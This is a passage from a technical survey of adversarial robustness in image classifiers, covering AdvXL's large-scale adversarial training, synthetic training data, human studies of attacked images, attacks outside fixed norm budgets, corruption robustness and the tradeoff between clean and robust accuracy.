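| Shrunk to 112 by 112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
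| One block with a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| A random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking worked best, probably because it keeps a coarse view of the whole picture, whereas the other two methods discard most of it.

Increasing the attack from one step to three in the first stage doubled the computation but left robust accuracy at 52.5%. In the second stage, the same change raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%. Without a second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues also tried using the second stage's computation for a longer first stage, but this worked much worse than training in two stages. A network can therefore learn most of what it needs from weak attacks on small images, but it also needs some training under conditions close to those of the test.

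### Training on captions instead of labels

AdvXL's largest dataset, DataComp-1B, contains about 1.3 billion images from the web. The images have captions instead of class labels, so the usual cross-entropy loss doesn't apply. AdvXL instead uses the text encoder from a CLIP model, which has two networks that learn to convert matching images and captions into similar lists of numbers. AdvXL keeps this encoder fixed and trains only the image encoder.

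For a batch of images and their captions, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is:

loss = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

This is cross-entropy with the captions in the batch as the classes. The learned temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The full loss averages this term with a matching one for each caption, which compares the caption with all the images in the batch. PGD perturbs the images to raise the loss, as it does with labels.

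Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others, and τ is 0.05. The image's own caption gets a probability of 0.87, and the loss is 0.14. If an attack lowers the first similarity to 0.2 and raises the second to 0.25, the probability falls to 0.26 and the loss rises to 1.35. Training then moves the attacked image back towards its caption.

Captions also describe things that no fixed list of classes covers, so the network can learn from pictures outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The size of the text encoder made almost no difference, with three sizes giving robust accuracies between 62.2% and 62.3%.

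### Network size, data and length of training

Wang, Li and colleagues then varied the network, the dataset and the length of the first stage. ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, has about 13 million images, and LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images from the web. Counts of image presentations include repeats, and robust accuracy is again measured against 20 steps of PGD. Compute is in the paper's unit of 10¹⁹ operations.

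| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Presentations in first stage | Compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
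| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2,560 million | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5,120 million | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Larger networks needed more data to be worthwhile. On ImageNet alone, replacing ViT-L with ViT-H more than tripled the compute and added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same replacement added 2.2 points. The CIFAR-10 scaling laws also favour increasing network size and data together.

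In the only comparison that changes just the data, adding ImageNet-21K to ViT-L's training raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the same number of image presentations. Tripling the presentations then added 2.2 points. Wang, Li and colleagues had found little benefit from training longer on ImageNet alone, so more varied images seem to make longer training useful, as synthetic images do on CIFAR-10.

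The largest improvement in robust accuracy, 7.7 points, came when ViT-H moved from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B. That move made the dataset about 100 times larger, increased the number of image presentations 6.5-fold and replaced labels with captions, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Accuracy was still rising at the largest scale tested.

The best architecture also depended on the amount of data. ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more robust than ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone, but ViT-L/16 was 3.7 points ahead of ConvNeXt-L with LAION-400M. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results of Wu, Song and colleagues, whose transformers overtook WideResNets when trained on 50 million synthetic images.

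### Accuracy under three norms

Wang, Li and colleagues trained their final networks on images of 84 by 84 pixels in the first stage, using two attack steps. The largest network, ViT-g/14, divides each image of this size into 36 patches. They trained it on 5.12 billion images in this stage, or about four passes through DataComp-1B, then on 38.4 million at 224 by 224 and 6.4 million at 336 by 336.

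The table compares the results with earlier networks under AutoAttack. All of them were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The budgets are 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1.

| Network | Weights | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, new stem | 198 million | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same, tested at 320 by 320 | 198 million | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
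| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | about 630 million | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The claimed gains of 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points are the differences between ViT-g/14 and the best earlier network in each column. The gain under ℓ∞ is much larger than any single improvement on CIFAR-10 since 2021. But the networks' training data also differed greatly, because the earlier ones were not trained on a billion web images.

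The ℓ2 and ℓ1 figures depend heavily on the size of the test image. Testing ConvNeXt-L at 320 by 320 pixels instead of 224 by 224 raised its accuracy by 9.2 points under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1. These budgets limit the total change to an image, so the average change allowed per pixel value is smaller in a larger image. Singh and colleagues found that the ℓ2 gain almost disappeared for one of their networks when they increased the budget in proportion to the image's width. AdvXL's last stage used 336-pixel images, so the network tested at 320 pixels is a reasonable comparison, and resolution probably explains little of the claimed gains.

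Training ViT-g/14 took 12 times as much compute as training Swin-L. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much. Their figures match a count that treats a multiplication and an addition as one operation and leaves out the backward passes. By Bartoldson and colleagues' method, the run took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly twice as much as the largest CIFAR-10 run. Small images made the run possible, since the first stage used them and took about nine tenths of the computation.

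Moving from ViT-H/14 to ViT-g/14 took 60% more compute and raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 1.2 points, but it did not raise clean accuracy. UCSC-VLAA published both networks' weights in its code repository *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), so other groups can test the networks with stronger attacks.

### Synthetic images on ImageNet

A year later, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They increased the amount of synthetic data and the size of the network. They also changed the training strategy to reduce the loss oscillations and overfitting to the attacks that occurred during training. Enough synthetic images had eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, but these results suggest that the same remedy may not be sufficient on ImageNet.

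Their result is 0.54 points higher than AdvXL's. On RobustBench's 5,000 test images, that would be a difference of 27 images. The standard error of a score near 71% is about 0.6 points, so the two methods are best treated as tied. This suggests that a recipe with synthetic images can match one that uses more than a billion captioned web images.

It doesn't show how much the synthetic images contributed, because the network's size and the training strategy changed too. In the smaller experiments of Huang, Chen and Lin, which isolate the effect better, synthetic images added three to five points. If the generator trained on a larger dataset than the classifier did, as in the TinyImageNet experiments, part of such a gain can come from real images that the classifier never saw.

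*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that training on about 1% of the synthetic images, chosen for their similarity to the test images, can give about as much robustness as training on the full set. The test images that benefited most also had the most similar synthetic images. The paper concludes that benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness carries over to new images. However, a good generator should produce some images close to any real photograph, including those in the test set, so similarity alone doesn't prove that the scores are inflated. The result also doesn't give developers a way to train on less data, since choosing the 1% subset requires the test images.

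### Larger datasets without adversarial training

Ordinary image models have trained on even more data than AdvXL, and some of them withstand many kinds of altered images well. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 such models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six kinds of alteration:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
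- two families of semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the image;
- manipulations involving objects from COCO, another image dataset;
- common corruptions from the ImageNet-C benchmark;
- artistic versions of objects from the ImageNet-R benchmark.

They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the alteration. For some benchmarks they had no matching originals, so they estimated the rate. Averaged over the six kinds, the success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in weights.

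Larger models usually train on larger datasets, so each of these trends includes part of the other. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore also fitted both together:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights)

By this formula, training on a thousand times as many images would lower the success rate by only 1.4 points for a model of fixed size, while doubling the number of weights would lower it by 3.8 points. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well. The 36 models differ in architecture, training method and data quality, so the formula describes this collection and can't show the effect of changing only one factor.

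These results measure a different kind of robustness from AdvXL's 71.0%. The alterations are often plainly visible and have no size limit, but they are not worst cases computed from the model's gradients. A model can classify nearly all such images correctly and still fail on a tiny perturbation designed for it. Extra training images alone did not protect Carmon and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network from such perturbations. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks on their 36 models to future work.

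They did train on one of their own alterations, fine-tuning three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with geometric patterns overlaid on half of the images. The networks became more robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to patterns in colours they hadn't seen.

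## What a fixed perturbation budget leaves out

Robust accuracy is calculated as if every image within the perturbation budget still shows its original class, but some attacked images no longer do. It also excludes every change that exceeds the budget, and many harmful changes to an image are outside any small budget.

### Attacked images that people misclassify

AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. To check whether the altered images still showed their labeled class, they had three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, classify them. Each participant chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

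An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. There were 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most participants chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score:

- before removal: 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71%
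- after removal: 7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

The estimate of human accuracy uses the full set. On average, the three people gave the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 images, or 64%. Assuming they would also have classified correctly the 7,371 images the network got right, their accuracy would be (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4, which was right on 1,160 of the 2,629 images. On valid images alone, the human estimate is 96.46%.

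Invalid images therefore make up 28% of the network's errors. At least some participants could still identify the images behind the other 72%, so most of the gap between the network's robust accuracy and 100% is a real weakness of the network.

### How reliable the human study is

All three people belonged to the research team, so they knew CIFAR-10 well and may have had expectations about the result. Three people are also too few to show how much human judgements vary. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and have put some of the images in a public online quiz.

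The human accuracy estimate of 90.46% generously assumes perfect accuracy on the other 7,371 attacked images, which nobody classified. If people were right on 97% of them, the estimate would fall to 88.2%. The match between the human estimate and the predicted 90% plateau therefore only weakly supports either figure.

Some images may also have been unclear before the attack. Human accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, which implies that people misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. The images are small and blurry, and those that fool a strong network probably include many of the hardest to recognize.

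The corrected score of 79.49% is also biased upward, because the participants looked only at images that the network got wrong, and removing invalid ones could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 images counted as successes could also have invalid versions within the budget. A network that keeps the original label on such a version gets credit for an answer that people would call wrong.

Invalid images can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looked like something between a horse and a dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in training. The training loss would still push the network to classify it as a horse. The paper gives only this example, so the share of invalid training images is unknown.

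### Perturbations that change human judgements

Larger experiments confirm that small perturbations can change what people see, provided the perturbations are computed using a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ResNet-50 networks to perturb ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal. They showed each perturbed image to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked which of the nine animals it showed.

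With an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of the participants' answers, while perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. The adversarially trained network had been trained with a budget of only 3. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so short viewing times don't explain the result.

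The perturbations could also steer people towards a chosen animal. Participants picked the target class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with a picture of the target animal, within the same budget, did no better than leaving it unchanged. The robust network had therefore learned which small changes make a dog look like a cat to people as well as to other networks.

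Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network, which they had not used to compute the perturbations. The perturbations had to be about twice as strong to mislead people as often as they misled the network.

These results support the finding that attacks on robust networks can produce invalid images, but they don't show that such images are common at ImageNet's usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. An ℓ2 length of 30 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values changes each one by about 20/255. The usual budget allows an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1, about a fifth as much.

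### Robust networks that miss real changes

Robust accuracy measures how well a classifier avoids changing its answer when a perturbation leaves the true class the same. It does not measure the opposite failure, in which the true class changes but the classifier keeps its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training against the first failure can make the second worse.

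In one study, researchers altered MNIST digits so that people would read them as a different digit. For each test image, a program found the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it within the perturbation budget. The researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the labels given to an image agreed on a new class for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

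They then tested a network with a mathematical proof of at least 87% robust accuracy at this budget. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatic images, but agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with the people on 12% of the handmade images, close to random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that now show a different digit.

Adversarial training had a similar effect. When people saw an image as having changed class at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

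No perturbation budget can fully separate changes that alter what a picture shows from changes that don't, because a norm doesn't measure meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a small goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. A budget of 20 requires the classifier to ignore the pineapple as well as the noise, while a budget of 18 covers neither. They also proved that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with such a distance could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

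The MNIST budgets are far larger than those used for photographs. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues expected the conflict to appear on photographs only once networks became much more robust. They cited evidence that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people on CIFAR-10.

The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that the conflict now occurs at the usual budget for about 7% of the test images. When the network and most people agreed on a new class, the network's answer still counts as an error. Training a network to keep the original class in these cases would teach it to ignore changes that people can see.

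### Larger budgets and other norms

Robustness on photographs extends somewhat beyond the budget used in training. Singh and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-B that had been trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered images, 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Accuracy did not collapse suddenly, but each further step of 2/255 reduced it by more than the last.

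The version that Singh and colleagues trained further at 8/255 scored only about three points higher at that budget, and its clean accuracy was about four points lower. On MNIST, by contrast, a network trained with PGD at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. This may be because MNIST networks learn to threshold the pixels, which works only up to a certain perturbation size.

Robustness to one norm poorly predicts robustness to another. The networks in the next table were all trained against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack at budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. Another group had trained the first two networks for 100 passes each, with one attack step.

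| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.54% | 18.16% | 3.90% |
| ViT-S | 36.56% | 41.40% | 21.82% |
| ConvNeXt-B, new stem | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| ViT-B, new stem | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-S are almost equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but ViT-S is more than five times as accurate under ℓ1 attacks. ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-S by almost 20 points under ℓ∞ but by less than two under ℓ1. Ranking these networks by ℓ∞ accuracy alone would hide both facts. Scale helps, but AdvXL's largest network still scored 24 points lower under ℓ1 than under ℓ∞.

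### Attacks that the training did not include

Real attackers don't have to respect a norm at all. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test from six attacks that developers should not use in training. One is an ℓ1 attack, and the others work as follows:

- Elastic warps the image by moving its pixels short distances.
- JPEG changes the frequencies in which the JPEG format stores an image.
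- Fog covers the image with computed patches of fog.
- Snow adds snowflakes and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor overlays a pattern of stripes.

Each attack uses the network's gradients to find the most harmful version of its effect. Optimised snowflakes, for example, can be fainter than random ones and still fool a network.

The attacks differ in strength, so plain accuracies aren't comparable. Kang and colleagues therefore divided a network's accuracy by that of specialists, which are networks that trained against the attack in question:

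score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the specialists' accuracies at the same sizes)

If the network's six accuracies add up to 210% and the specialists' to 420%, the score is 50. The unforeseen score is the average over the six attacks. The table gives results on 100 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks with different budgets.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
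|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at 4/255 tripled the unforeseen score, so adversarial training gives some protection against attacks it didn't include. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the unforeseen score by almost five. Kang and colleagues think the networks trained at 16/255 had adapted too closely to ℓ∞ perturbations.

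The kind of perturbation used in training clearly matters, and the loss of clean accuracy is not enough to explain the result. Clean accuracy fell by about the same proportion over this range, but training against ℓ2 attacks with a length of 4,800/255, or about 19, gave an even lower clean accuracy of 68.3% with an unforeseen score of 50.5. The best unforeseen score from ℓ2 training was 50.7, so even that network was only about half as accurate as the specialists.

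In a revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann and colleagues expanded the test to nineteen attacks that no norm describes, eighteen of them new.

Small movements of the whole picture also fall outside the usual budgets. People hardly notice when an image shifts by one pixel, but the shift can turn a black pixel at a sharp edge white, a change of 255/255, or 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget. Kang and colleagues found that a network trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to withstand the elastic attack when the warping was slight but failed when it was stronger.

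A developer can add small rotations and shifts to the training attack, but this makes training harder. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against an attacker who rotated and shifted each digit slightly before adding an ℓ∞ perturbation. Networks had more difficulty learning to withstand the combined attack as the ℓ∞ budget grew. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on digits that had changed class, although networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

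### Common corruptions and stylised images

Most damage to real images is accidental. Benchmarks of common corruptions apply effects such as noise, blur and bad weather to a test set and measure average accuracy.

Synthetic images improve robustness to image corruptions much less than they improve adversarial training. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers on the million EDM images that Wang, Pang and colleagues had released. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set, rose only from 71.55% to 72.76%. In adversarial training, a million images from the same generator had raised robust accuracy by about nine points.

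Siedel and colleagues got larger gains by repainting some of the training images in the style of randomly chosen paintings. Their method passes the photograph and the painting through a network and adjusts each channel of the photograph's features:

new value = σ(painting) · (value − μ(photograph)) / σ(photograph) + μ(painting)

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a channel has values of 1 and 3 for the photograph, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the same channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 for the painting, the photograph's values become 6 and 14. A second network turns the adjusted features back into an image with the photograph's shapes and the painting's colours and textures.

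The next table shows how each ingredient affected a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version. TrivialAugment applies a random edit, such as a rotation or colour change, to each training image.

| Added to ordinary training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.43% | 48.84% |
| Synthetic images | 80.26% | 51.96% |
| Stylisation | 78.94% | 62.27% |
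| TrivialAugment | 81.85% | 65.87% |
| Stylisation and TrivialAugment | 82.09% | 70.10% |
| All three | 82.40% | 71.56% |

Synthetic images added only 1.5 points on corrupted images once the other two methods were in use. Siedel and colleagues suggest that stylisation works well on synthetic images because it replaces their unrealistic textures while keeping their shapes. Stylising all the synthetic CIFAR-10 images raised their FID, the usual measure of image quality, where lower is better, from 2.52 to 52.03. This is further evidence that a low FID isn't necessary for useful training data.

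The method reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 97.01% on clean images after 600 epochs of training with random erasing and added noise. The previous best method reached 92.8% on CIFAR-10-C in an equally long run. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so they probably have almost no robustness to white-box attacks, although Siedel and colleagues did not test this.

### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

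Adversarial training has usually lowered accuracy on unaltered images too. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues gave the best-known explanation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). In their example, each data point has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and d + 1 numbers:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂ to x_{d+1} = η · y + noise with a standard deviation of 1

The first number is a strong but imperfect clue to the label. Each of the others is a very weak clue, but together they can predict the label almost perfectly.

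Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The average of the weak clues is 0.03 · y with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak clue from an average of 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y, which reduces the same classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't flip that number's sign. It is more robust, but its clean accuracy is almost five points lower.

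Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this loss. If the clean error is at most δ, then:

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, because the same evidence calls for opposite answers with and without an attack. When the first number and the weak clues point to different labels, the first number is almost always wrong in unaltered data, while the weak clues are usually wrong under attack. More training data can't raise this limit, because it applies even to a learner that knows the true distribution.

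### When more data reduces the loss

Photographs may differ from this example. People recognise most objects accurately and aren't fooled by small perturbations that leave the class visible, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist for most images. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues asked why adversarial training would still lower clean accuracy when such a classifier exists, and concluded that a shortage of data can be enough to cause the drop.

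A small regression problem shows how. The output equals the first of two inputs, so the correct weights are (1, 0). The inputs are uncorrelated, with average squares of 1 and 10. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its examples.

1. With no examples, it chooses (0, 0). The average squared error is 1.
2. Someone adds one example with inputs (1, 1) and the correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit are (0.5, 0.5), and the error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.
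3. The learner now also gets many unlabelled inputs and keeps its predictions on them as close as possible to those of the first model, while still fitting the new example. It chooses about (0.91, 0.09), and the error falls to 0.09.

The added example was correct, like an attacked image with the right label, but it made the model worse. There was too little training data to show that the second input varies a lot and should have a small weight. Unlabelled inputs supplied this information. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in linear regression without noise, using unlabelled data in this way never raises the ordinary error. The images that Carmon and colleagues labelled with an ordinary classifier play a similar role in adversarial training.

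The results on CIFAR-10 agree with this account. Half a million extra real images raised both the clean and robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' largest network. If the conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' example were the main cause of the loss of accuracy, extra data should not have raised both.

### Both accuracies on the leaderboard

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern over a longer period. The 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the best network of 2024 has 93.68% and 73.71%. Clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points while robust accuracy rose by almost 30. The gap in clean accuracy between these networks and the leaderboard's undefended network shrank from 7.6 points to 1.1.

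This comparison understates the remaining loss, because the 2024 network has ten times as many weights as the undefended one and trained on far more images. The best ordinary classifier's clean accuracy is still 5.8 points higher. A fair measurement would train the same large network on the same images with and without attacks.

More data has made better combinations of clean and robust accuracy possible, but developers still have to balance the two once the data and network are fixed. Raising β in TRADES lowers clean accuracy, and Kang and colleagues show that training with a larger perturbation budget does too.

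Two leaderboard entries combine an ordinary ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16, so the balance between clean and robust accuracy is set after training. One has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, and the other has 95.23% and 68.06%. Single robust networks of similar size, trained on 50 million synthetic images, have about 93.3% and 71%. Compared with these, the combinations gain about two points of clean accuracy and lose between one and three points of robust accuracy.
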